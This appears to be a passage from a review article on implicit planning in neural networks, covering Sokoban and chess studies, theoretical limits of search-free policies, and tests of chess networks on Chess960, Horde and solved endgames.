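*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) trained a network on this game by trial and error, with no search and no built-in model of what each move does. The network runs its three layers three times before each move and carries its activations over from one move to the next. It solved 99% of ordinary test levels. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but adding three more reduced its success rate by only 3.5%. When the researchers made it compute for a few steps before its first move, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A player that merely recognized the first move should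 gain nothing from the delay.

Guez and colleagues also compared learned planning with an explicit search. A version of the network with nine separate layers solved 80% of the hardest levels in less than 48 minutes of total running time. A tree search guided by a much smaller network solved 94% but took 10 hours.

Earlier work judged planning by behavior alone. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked inside a network of the same design. Its probes predicted, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate during extra waiting steps, and the network sometimes dropped a blocked route and found a longer one.

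To check that the network followed these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then added numbers to its activations. These represented "never" along the short route and the correct direction at the start of the long one. At the layer where this worked best, the player walked the long way in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random numbers of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

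The network even learned to get more time to plan by walking in circles. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that it sometimes did this early in a level without touching a box, although every step carried a small penalty. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers gave it six waiting steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. Leela's policy network cannot get extra time, because it uses the same number of layers for every move.

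A later study traced the procedure to individual parts of the network. According to Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, it works roughly like this:

1. The network marks possible pushes next to the boxes and next to the targets.
2. It extends these marks square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and turns mainly when it cannot go straight on.
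3. If a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases it, so that another path can take its place.
4. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger signal suppresses the weaker one.

The weights that extend a path encode where a box ends up after a push, so the network has learned part of a model of the game. This makes pattern recognition a much less convincing explanation here than in chess, because the network applies the same small steps on every part of the board and can chain them into routes that did not appear in its training.

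It is still not a full search. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that the network estimates the value of each plan and picks the best, and found none, though they had low confidence in this result. The later work explains how the network can choose without such estimates. It tends to choose shorter paths because they connect a box to a target sooner, not because it counts the steps.

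The procedure also carries over only partly to new levels. The 2024 study adapted the network's output so it could play on boards larger than the 10-by-10 ones used in training. The network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both directions and 221 of 486 that were no larger than its training boards. It solved simple zigzag corridors up to 15 by 15 but failed from 16 by 16 up, however much time it was given. Taufeeque and colleagues later got it to solve a 40-by-40 level by making the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong. The network had apparently learned steps that work on boards of any size, but at a strength that suited only the distances in its training levels.

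### Predicting a continuation before choosing a move

Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, built a chess network that, unlike the Leela and Sokoban networks, was designed to look ahead. It has to predict a continuation before it moves, but it does not use a search tree. They adapted diffusion, a method best known from image generators, which turn random noise into a picture over many rounds.

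The network receives the current position followed by a row of blanks. The first blank stands for the next move and the others for what comes after it, up to a horizon of four. The network gradually fills in the blanks over 20 rounds of prediction, and the program then plays the move in the first blank. Every entry can influence every other, so a prediction about later play can change the first move.

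This puts the method between a one-pass policy and a search. It takes about 20 passes through a small, 7-million-parameter network, while a policy takes one. Like a search, it generates a possible future when choosing a move. But it generates only one continuation, based on what the network learned in training, whereas a search program works out each position from the rules. If the network predicts the wrong reply in an unfamiliar position, the method has no separate step to try the opponent's other replies, which minimax would consider.

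## Why might a learned policy fail where a search would succeed?

Even if a network looks ahead internally, it can do so only in ways it learned during training, while an explicit search generates continuations from the rules of the game. Four arguments suggest that this difference should matter most in new situations. They concern how training weighs mistakes, where mistakes lead, how much computation a forward pass allows, and how complicated a good policy can be compared with the rules. None of these arguments shows how much worse a policy will play, so researchers have had to measure that. Search also has weaknesses of its own.

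### Rare traps barely affect training

Training reduces a network's average error, so rare positions have little influence on what the network learns. If a trap occurs in 1 of every 10,000 positions, falling for it every time lowers the network's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Networks usually train on log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. But even if the network gives the right move a probability of only 0.1% in the trap, the loss of about 6.9 there adds just 0.0007 to the average.

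A network can have an excellent average score and still fail completely on a rare type of position, but such a failure is not certain. A network with enough capacity can learn rare positions without getting worse at common ones, and a type that makes up 1 in 10,000 of the 530 million positions that Ruoss and colleagues collected would still have 53,000 examples. Failure is more likely on a trap that occurs once in 100 million positions, because the data would contain only about five examples.

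A search that tries every move finds a two-ply trap after examining about 900 positions, however rare the trap was in training. Monte Carlo tree search is less reliable because it averages results and may not visit the crucial reply often enough. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) describes earlier experiments in which a standard version of the algorithm tended to misjudge "shallow traps," where the opponent has a short forced win.

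### One mistake can lead to unfamiliar positions

A policy that learns by imitation sees the states its teacher reached. After a mistake, it may face states the teacher never visited, make more mistakes there, and drift further away. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Let T be the number of decisions, each costing between 0 and 1, and let ε be the learner's error rate in the states its teacher visits. If J is the expected total cost, then

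J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε.

For example, take T = 40 decisions and an error rate ε of 1%. If mistakes had no effect on later decisions, the learner would make 0.4 mistakes on average. If it instead got every decision wrong after its first mistake, it would average about 7.2. With 80 decisions it would average about 25, so doubling the number of decisions more than triples the number of mistakes. In some problems the extra loss grows with the square of T, so no general bound based only on T and ε can grow more slowly than that.

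Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a policy on the teacher's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat.

The bound then becomes

J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε′ + a constant.

Here ε′ is the lowest average error that any policy of the allowed type could achieve on the states collected. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost grows linearly with T only if u stays small, so the teacher must be able to recover from the learner's mistakes. In the worst case u is as large as T, and the correction does not improve the bound. The proof also requires enough rounds of correction and a strongly convex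 loss, a condition that deep networks generally do not satisfy.

Mistakes in chess are often hard to recover from. Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled positions 10 and 36 plies into games and used Stockfish to judge which side was better after each possible move. In 40% to 50% of the positions, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move changed which side was better. This overstates the danger, because it also counts moves that turn a tiny advantage into a tiny disadvantage.

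A chess game, however, has only one result, so a mistake can do no more harm once the game is lost. An imitator with a 1% error rate per move departs from its teacher in about 33% of 40-move games, and it can do worse than the teacher only in those games. Its average result is therefore worse by at most Tε, rather than T²ε, where T is the number of moves and ε is the error rate.

Even when lost reward does add up at every step, plain imitation can do better than the older bound suggests. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyzed imitation trained on log loss, comparing the learner with its teacher over whole episodes. They proved that, for a given number of demonstrations, the reward lost relative to the teacher grows only linearly with the horizon. If the total reward has a fixed range, the lost reward doesn't grow at all. In their experiments with a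 simulated walker and an Atari game, longer horizons did not make imitation worse.

Their result requires a teacher that always acts the same way in the same state, and a learner that uses the same weights at every step and can represent the teacher's policy exactly. That last condition is doubtful when the teacher is a search, since even the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues did not fully reproduce Stockfish. The guarantee also assumes that the learner starts from the same kinds of states as the teacher, so it does not cover a network that trained on standard chess and then plays Chess960.

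Imitation is riskier when actions are continuous, as in steering a robot. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the errors of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances normally die out. In one test system, doing nothing caused larger errors at first but eventually worked better than any of the learned policies. Committing to several actions at a time or training on more varied demonstrations can avoid the problem. The proof also assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions. Some methods that use this knowledge avoid the exponential growth, but they may need a great deal of computation.

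A search works from the current position, so it does not depend on a teacher having reached that position, though its value function may be less accurate there. Self-play without search also lets a policy train on the positions its own mistakes lead to, but when Miłosz and colleagues briefly trained their chess network this way, its playing strength improved only slightly. Drift into unfamiliar positions may therefore explain little of the gap between chess programs with and without search.

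### A forward pass has a fixed amount of computation

A network uses the same number of layers on every position, while a search can run longer on hard ones. Complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, helps make this difference precise.

An ordinary chessboard has only one size, so theorists study chess on an n-by-n board, with one king per side and more of the other pieces as the board grows. They ask how hard it is to decide whether the player to move can force a win. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) reviews the main results. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved that the problem is EXP-complete if no rule ends long games in a draw. It is then among the hardest problems a computer can solve in exponential time, and no method that runs in polynomial time can always be right. Storer showed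 that the problem is PSPACE-complete if a draw rule limits games to a polynomial number of moves, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that transformers with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of simple gates. Widening the layers does not remove this limit, according to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026). Every problem in TC⁰ can be solved in polynomial time. Chess generalized to boards of any size is EXP-complete, which means it has no polynomial-time solution, so none of these transformers can judge every position in it correctly.

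But the same theorem rules out every polynomial-time search. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that running a transformer any fixed number of times is still a shallow computation. By the same reasoning, a tree search that always stops after 400 network evaluations is shallow too. The theoretical advantage of search comes from being able to use more evaluations when a problem requires them.

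The results also leave open how well a network can play on an 8-by-8 board. That board has about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ positions, so a table could in principle list the best move in each one. The table would be far too large to build, but theorems about growing boards cannot rule out a compact network that plays just as well. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their limits apply to sufficiently large inputs, and that transformers may easily solve small cases.

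The hardness proofs also use specially constructed positions. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein suspected that "players would have a hard time trying to reach our board positions" from a reasonable start. A policy could fail on such positions and still be right in nearly every position that occurs in games.

He and colleagues distinguish tasks by how well a shallow computation can do on average as the input grows.

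| Type of task | Best accuracy of a shallow computation on long inputs |
|---|---|
| Inherently serial | Wrong on some inputs, but possibly right on almost all |
| Average-case serial | Below 100% by at least a fixed margin |
| Maximally serial | Practically no better than guessing |

One maximally serial task is to combine a sequence of rearrangements of five objects and give the overall result, which has 60 possible values. Small transformers that wrote down the running result after each step solved sequences of every length tested, up to 128. Transformers that had to answer immediately succeeded only on short sequences, though adding layers let them handle longer ones.

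Following a line of chess moves also requires tracking successive changes, but no one has shown that ordinary chess positions are this hard for shallow computation. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that sequential decision problems are inherently serial in general, but that a parallel method may still solve most practical cases or come close enough to the right answer.

The size of a network may be a more immediate limit than its depth. A fixed number of layers would be enough to find a mate in five if the network could check every line in parallel. But a mate in five takes nine plies, and with 30 legal moves per ply, that makes about 20 trillion lines. A network with a few hundred million weights has to rely on shortcuts, which may not work in unfamiliar positions.

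### The rules can be simpler than the policy

The rules of chess fit on a few pages, but nobody can write down a perfect policy that briefly. In *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Luo and Ma (2019) constructed a toy problem and proved that its rules are simpler than its optimal policy.

The state is a number between 0 and 1, and the player earns a point at each step where it is at least ½. The player can then double the number and drop any whole part, or take a small penalty to do the same and also add 2^(−H), where H is roughly the number of future steps that matter.

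The problem is easier to follow in binary, where doubling moves every digit one place to the left and the player earns a point if the first digit is 1. Let H be 4 and the number be 0.101101. Doubling gives 0.01101, whose fourth digit is 0. Paying the fee adds 0.0001 and gives 0.01111. After three more doublings, the new 1 reaches the first place and the player earns a point.

The best policy is to take the penalized action exactly when binary digit H + 1 of the current number is 0. As the number increases from 0 to 1, that digit switches back and forth, so the best action alternates across 2^(H+1) intervals. There are 32 intervals when H is 4 and about 2.1 million when H is 20. The rules stay simple because the graph of each action has at most three straight pieces. Dong and colleagues proved that no network with a fixed number of layers and a width that grows polynomially with H can achieve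 close to the maximum reward as H grows.

A policy trained on a million random examples with H = 20 would have no examples from about 62% of the intervals, and could only guess there unless it discovered the digit pattern. A planner with the two rules can work out the best action for any number, whether or not it has encountered a similar one. Planning only part of the way also helps. Each extra step of lookahead halves the number of pieces the value function needs, so ten steps reduce it to 2,048, but a simple planner then has to try about a thousand sequences of actions.

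The gap also appears in other problems. Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems whose rules had at most four pieces, and in 8.6% of them the best policy had more than 100 pieces. When they designed the rules to fluctuate more, the best policy had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7% of problems. In one such problem, a network with 16,384 hidden units had not found a near-optimal policy after a million training episodes, but adding three steps of planning brought it close to the best possible reward.

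The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Four steps of planning helped considerably in controlling a simulated humanoid but made little difference in simpler environments. The researchers found no realistic task in which a sufficiently large network could not learn to match the best known method. In several tasks, planning sped up learning but brought no further benefit once the policy had enough data. Faster learning still matters in new situations, where data are scarce.

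Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, linked this gap to the limits of shallow circuits by proving that, in a broad class of problems, small circuits of fixed depth can express the rules, but circuits of that kind need exponential size to express the value of each action. However, *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a problem in which only the values are hard to compute. Shallow circuits can express both its rules and its best policy, so a policy could solve it perfectly without search.

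Sometimes the rules are harder to learn than a good policy. In a video game with an elaborately animated background, the next image may be hard to predict even though the background doesn't affect which action is right. A policy can ignore the background, while a planner that tries to predict every detail may waste computation or make mistakes.

### Search favors overestimates

Search can correct a policy only if it has an accurate model and a sound way to evaluate the positions it reaches. Board games provide exact rules, but in other settings a program may have to learn its model. If the model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all of a 50-step sequence right only about 60% of the time. Even with exact rules, a program may predict its opponent badly, as happened in Stratego when an unrestrained search played worse than the policy alone.

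Even if evaluation errors average zero, a program that chooses the move with the highest estimate tends to overestimate that move's value. Suppose ten moves each have a true value of 0.50, and the program's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the estimate for the chosen move will average about 0.65, which is 0.15 too high.

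The mistake does no harm here because the ten moves are equally good. But if there is also a safe move that the program correctly values at 0.60, the program will choose one of the ten worse moves about 82% of the time, because it usually values at least one of them above 0.60.

A one-pass program that compares the values of its legal moves has the same bias. A search can make it worse because it evaluates many more positions and so has more chances to find one that the network badly overrates. With 1,000 equal positions, the highest estimate would be about 0.32 too high on average. This is only a rough guide for games, because minimax also takes minimums for the opponent, which lower the estimate, and Monte Carlo tree search averages its results. But errors are likely to be larger in unfamiliar positions, so a search may favor the positions its network evaluates least accurately. In Go,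 opponents have deliberately created such positions to beat programs that search.

### When deeper search makes worse choices

In the 1980s, researchers found artificial games in which looking further ahead made minimax choose worse moves. They called this lookahead pathology.

White has two moves, one winning and one losing, and Black has ten replies to each. White is still winning after any reply to the winning move, but only one of the ten replies to the losing move beats White. The value function labels each position as won or lost for White, and its errors are independent. If both moves get the same label, White chooses between them at random.

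| Where the program evaluates | Accuracy of each evaluation | Chance of choosing the winning move |
|---|---|---|
| Right after White's move | 90% | 90% |
| After Black's reply | 90% | 65% |
| After Black's reply | 99% | 95% |

Minimax identifies the winning move only if the value function evaluates all ten replies correctly. At 90% accuracy, this happens 35% of the time. Minimax labels the losing move correctly 96% of the time, so both moves usually look lost and the program often has to guess. Looking further ahead helps only if the evaluations become accurate enough to offset the additional chances for error.

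In real games, looking ahead often makes positions easier to evaluate, because threats become obvious once a player carries them out. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013) found that, in the same kind of game, deeper search made play worse when the program could recognize wins only at the bottom of the game tree, but not when it could recognize them at various depths. Chess resembles the second case, because a program can identify checkmate whenever it occurs.

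Nguyen and Ramanujan report that a later analysis by Nau and colleagues found pathology, in which deeper search leads to worse play, to be strongest in games with many possible moves per turn, little similarity between neighboring positions, and evaluations that take only a few distinct values. The analysis found it uncommon in real games, though it could occur in certain parts of chess. *Research Re* (2024) notes that several studies of real programs found a strong association between deeper search and better play.

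Monte Carlo tree search can also get worse with more computation. Nguyen and Ramanujan studied artificial games in which every wrong move in a winning position loses. Far down the tree, the proportion of winning positions becomes almost the same after a good move as after a bad one, so averaging over many deep positions can hide the difference. They proved that more computation can worsen the results even with a perfect evaluation function if the search explores too evenly. The proof requires an extreme exploration constant, about 8,500 for a search of 1,000 positions, but in their experiments more computation also worsened the results in a range of these games.

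## Does play without search get worse in unfamiliar positions?

Chess networks that play without search get weaker in unfamiliar positions, and they lose more strength than programs that search. Across studies, the loss ranges from about 70 rating points for one strong network to several hundred for weaker ones. Most of the evidence comes from Chess960, with its shuffled starting positions, and from unusual combinations of pieces that researchers kept out of training.

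### Legal moves and good moves

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network to imitate Stockfish's preferred moves. They used the same training positions as Ruoss and colleagues but removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same color. These positions, which arise only when a pawn promotes, made up about 2.5 million of the original 528 million.

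Most chess programs let a network choose only among legal moves. Mészáros and colleagues removed this restriction so they could test separately whether the network followed the rules and whether it chose good moves.

| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Familiar positions from games | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
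| Puzzles with the removed piece combinations | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Game positions with same-colored bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network still mostly played legal moves in unfamiliar positions. On the unfamiliar puzzles it made four illegal moves in 1,000 positions, each time by moving a piece that was shielding its own king from attack. Even on the crowded boards, which had up to 15 white knights and four white rooks, nine in ten moves were legal.

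Move quality is harder to judge from this table, because agreement with Stockfish depends on how many good moves a position has. Mészáros and colleagues compared their version of Stockfish with the older one that had labeled the data, and the two chose the same move in only 63% of a sample of familiar positions. The network's 56.3% agreement is therefore close to the highest we could expect. In a position with three queens, many moves may win equally easily, so the 30.5% agreement there may be partly due to arbitrary choices between them.

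Puzzles allow a fairer comparison, because each has only one good move at every step. The network fully solved 58.8% of familiar puzzles and 54.7% of unfamiliar ones. With 1,000 puzzles of each type, the difference could be mostly chance, although the unfamiliar puzzles also had slightly shorter solutions. An extra queen or a second bishop on the same color may not change a fork or a mating attack much, so the network could apply patterns it had already learned. But a puzzle score doesn't guarantee strong play in whole games, as Miłosz and colleagues showed with their puzzle-trained network.

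In the Chess960 starting positions, the network relied heavily on habit. It advanced the d-pawn or c-pawn two squares in 72% of the 959 positions, while Stockfish's two most common moves covered only 31%. The arrangement of the pieces still had some effect on the network's moves. If it had played each move just as often overall but without regard to the arrangement, it would have matched Stockfish's choice about 12% of the time instead of 22.7%. Its high top-ten score is less impressive because a starting position has at most 20 legal moves.

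On the crowded boards, the network seems to have been almost unable to pick out the best moves. With nine knights and three rooks, White has very roughly 70 legal moves, so a random one would match Stockfish's first choice about 1.4% of the time and fall in its top ten about 14% of the time. The network's results were close to these. White is so far ahead on these boards that a move Stockfish ranks low may still win. But the result shows that a network can usually move the pieces correctly even when it apparently can't choose good moves.

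### Chess960 against weakened Stockfish

Whole games give a better measure of how much strength the network loses. Mészáros and colleagues entered it in a standard chess tournament and a Chess960 tournament against Stockfish at its five lowest skill levels. These versions still search, but random noise makes them choose worse moves. Each pair played 100 games.

The average rating in each tournament was set to zero, so the network's ratings of 88 in standard chess and −110 in Chess960 are not directly comparable. Its lead over each opponent is more informative.

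| Stockfish level | Network's lead in standard chess | Network's lead in Chess960 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −117 | −350 | −233 |
| 3 | −26 | −279 | −253 |
| 2 | 115 | −124 | −239 |
| 1 | 214 | −24 | −238 |
| 0 | 341 | 117 | −224 |

Against level 2, for example, the network's expected score fell from 66% to 33%. The drop was similar at every level, and the gap between the strongest and weakest versions of Stockfish hardly changed between the two games. This suggests the network got worse, rather than one of its opponents happening to be good at Chess960.

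The comparison may understate the effect of an unfamiliar start, because full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games. By the time the network took over, many pieces had probably moved from their unusual squares to sensible ones. The network never had to develop its pieces from a strange arrangement, the part of the game where its training should have helped least.

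Illegal moves may explain some of the fall in the network's overall score from 61% to 36%. Its moves were legal 99.92% of the time in standard games and 99.36% in Chess960. Assuming errors are independent, the chance of at least one illegal move in 40 moves is about 3% in standard chess and 23% in Chess960. If the network lost every game in which it made an illegal move, this could account for perhaps half of the fall. A program that checks the rules before moving would avoid these losses without looking ahead.

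This network was also weak, and a stronger one's play might worsen less in unfamiliar positions. Mészáros and colleagues cite estimates that Stockfish's level 2 has a rating of roughly 1,570 to 1,720, and the network was only somewhat stronger. One likely reason is that it learned only from preferred moves, the least effective of the three training targets that Ruoss and colleagues compared. It also trained for as many steps as their largest network but on much smaller batches, so it processed about a sixteenth as many examples.

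### Similar ratings on Lichess

Mészáros and colleagues also let the network play on Lichess, where the drop seemed to disappear. It was rated 1550 in bullet chess, which is faster than blitz, and 1571 in Chess960. They suggest that human opponents also depend on memorized openings and familiar patterns, so both sides get worse in Chess960. Stockfish searches the same way whatever the starting arrangement, so it would expose the network's weakness more clearly.

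Play without search plausibly gets worse in unfamiliar positions. Bilalić and colleagues found that expert players lost the equivalent of around 200 rating points outside their own openings, which is not far from the network's rating loss against Stockfish. But the Lichess ratings are poor evidence for this, because the network faced very different opponents in the two games.

| | Bullet | Chess960 |
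|---|---|---|
| Games played | 100 | 100 |
| Games against humans | 14% | 57% |
| Average rating of opponents | 1572 | 2041 |
| Wins | 24% | 23% |
| Draws | 41% | 14% |
| Losses | 35% | 63% |

Most of the bullet opponents were bots, so the standard rating does not show how well the network would play standard chess against humans. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network was rated much higher against humans than against bots. If the same is true here, the larger share of human opponents in Chess960 could have raised the network's rating there and hidden a decline in its play.

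The ratings also come from separate pools of players. A rating of 1550 put the network above 48.5% of bullet players, while 1571 put it above only 42.9% of Chess960 players. Finally, the network receives only the current board, so it cannot tell when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. Mészáros and colleagues think this explains many of its draws on Lichess, and the network may have drawn some bullet games it could have won.

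### When the goal changes

Horde is a more drastic test because it changes the goal of the game. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black has the usual pieces. White still wins by checkmate, but Black wins by capturing everything White has.

The network still made legal moves 96% of the time, but it finished last in a tournament against five weakened programs. Over 500 games, it won 12% of its games as White and 18% as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 wins in 250 games as Black, but the table of individual results and the overall score of 15% imply that it won 45 games as Black and 76 in total.) On Lichess, its Horde rating of 1178 was higher than that of only 8.4% of players.

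Mészáros and colleagues infer from the network's better results as Black that it adapted to the new goal by capturing pieces. That is possible, but capturing pieces is also useful in standard chess, so the network would have learned to do it there. Black also won about 61% of the games that the other programs played among themselves, so the network may have done better as Black simply because Black is the easier side. The network's input describes the board but not the rules for winning, so nobody could tell it that the goal had changed.

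Lookahead can work in a game with a new goal, but only if someone gives the program that goal. Ordinary Stockfish could not take part because it plays for checkmate and White has no king, so Mészáros and colleagues used Fairy-Stockfish, a version that supports other forms of chess. Its weakest level won 68 of its 100 games against the network. A programmer can give a search program a new goal by changing how it recognizes a win, whereas a network like this one would need new training.

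### Stronger networks in Chess960

Ruoss and colleagues tested a small network that lost even more strength. With 9 million parameters and no search, it was rated 2054 in standard blitz against bots on Lichess but only 1539 in Chess960. They concluded that Chess960 was too different from the network's training data. The 515-point drop is hard to interpret because the ratings come from different pools, and the bots in the Chess960 pool may be stronger.

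The best evidence on larger networks comes from *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024). They built MAV, a 2.7-billion-parameter network that uses the architecture of Google's Gemini language models but learned only from records of board games. Its training data included 3.1 billion positions from standard chess and 1.2 billion from Chess960. They compared it with the 270-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues, which had not trained specifically on Chess960. Ratings in both games use a scale on which a simple tree search without a network scores zero.

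| Player | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| MAV with 2,000 simulations per move | 1,707 | 1,602 |
| Stockfish, level 15 | 1,520 | 1,436 |
| MAV with 100 simulations per move | 1,435 | 1,377 |
| Network of Ruoss and colleagues, no search | 1,370 | 1,208 |
| MAV, no search | 1,367 | 1,278 |
| Stockfish, level 10 | 1,225 | 1,141 |

Without search, the two networks were equally strong in standard chess. In Chess960, the network of Ruoss and colleagues was 70 points weaker than MAV, so it would be expected to score 40% against MAV. It dropped 78 points relative to each of the two Stockfish levels in the table, while MAV dropped only 5. Relative to the levels that were much stronger or weaker, it dropped between 111 and 225 points, but those estimates are less reliable because the matches were lopsided.

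The strong network lost some strength in Chess960, but apparently much less than the network Mészáros and colleagues trained. It also had to play from the starting position, without Stockfish to guide it through the opening. Wider experience of standard chess may have taught it more principles that hold in any arrangement. MAV, which had practice in Chess960, barely lost ground to Stockfish there, which suggests that unfamiliarity caused most of the strong network's loss. But MAV is also ten times as large, which could have helped it more in Chess960 than in standard chess.

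Schultz and colleagues also tested MAV on even stranger boards, placing random pieces on them, often in ways that could never arise in a game. MAV chose a legal move 99.6% of the time, compared with 99.9% in ordinary puzzles.

Search helped MAV about as much in Chess960 as in standard chess. A search of 100 simulations added 68 points in standard chess and 99 in Chess960, while 2,000 simulations added 340 and 324. Search might help more in unfamiliar positions, where it can correct the network's mistakes, but MAV had trained on both games, so Chess960 was fairly familiar to it. A direct test would measure what search adds in each game for a network trained only on standard chess, but none of these studies did that. Such a network loses more strength in Chess960 than Stockfish, which searches, but the two programs also evaluate positions differently.

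Newer networks may also behave differently. The ratings that Monroe and colleagues published for Chessformer come from standard chess, so they do not show whether its better design helps in unfamiliar arrangements.

### Do chess concepts survive an unfamiliar start?

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues examined whether the 270-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues internally represents strategic ideas that humans use, and whether those representations still work in Chess960. One of these ideas is the knight outpost, a square deep in the opponent's position where a pawn protects the knight.

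The researchers chose six concepts and took examples from an existing set of 1,500 standard positions that experts had labeled. For Chess960, players rated above 2200 labeled another 240 positions, 40 for each concept. The researchers then trained probes to tell from the network's activations whether a position contained each concept. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the accuracy of the most successful type of probe.

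| Concept | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the queenside pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| Advancing the kingside pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| Control of the center | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
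| Pawn play in the center | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |

Much of what the probes had learned from standard chess carried over to Chess960. Their accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points but stayed above 70%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns instead of abstract understanding, but if it had only memorized arrangements, the probes should have been close to guessing.

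The last column, for probes trained on Chess960, also weakens the conclusion. If the network represented the same concepts differently in Chess960, these probes should have recovered much of the lost accuracy. They were slightly more accurate for three concepts and less accurate for the other three. Either the positions are harder to classify, or 40 examples per concept are too few to train a good probe.

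It is also unclear how much these concepts matter for the network's play. In standard chess, the probes' accuracy was highest in the early layers and fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15, close to where the network settles on a move. A network can apparently play well without keeping human concepts in a form a probe can easily read, so losing some of them in Chess960 does not necessarily make its moves worse. Lomasov and colleagues describe the network's play in Chess960 as closer to amateur level, but they did not measure its strength. In Schultz and colleagues' tournament, the same network was stronger in Chess960 than level 10 of Stockfish, which is far beyond amateur level.

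### Errors in solved endgames

Chess endgames with few pieces allow a more exact test, because computers have worked out the result of perfect play from every position. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used these solutions to check an earlier version of Leela Chess Zero. They tested every position with three or four pieces, including the kings, where a wrong move could change the result. Many of these positions would rarely occur in a real game. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

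| Endgame | Positions | Mistakes by the policy alone | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |

The policy was wrong in only about 0.2% of these positions, and adding a fairly small search to the same network removed 98.5% of its mistakes.

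Good training mattered even more than search. Haque and colleagues ran the same test on a version of the network from very early in its training. Even with 400 simulations per move, it made 171,936 mistakes in the six endgames, compared with 47,581 for the well-trained policy without search. Search can make up for occasional errors, but it could not make up for how little this early network had learned about these endgames.

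The mistakes were also concentrated in uncommon types of position. In queen against rook, only 3.4% of the tested positions were draws. The policy went wrong in 2.0% of them, compared with 0.15% of the winning positions. Haque and colleagues also grouped positions by the number of plies to checkmate, and the policy made more errors in groups with fewer positions. This would be expected if training gives little weight to rare cases. However, they counted how common the positions were among all possible endgames, not in the training data, and the rare ones may also be harder. With search, all the remaining errors in queen against rook came from positions where checkmate was far away.

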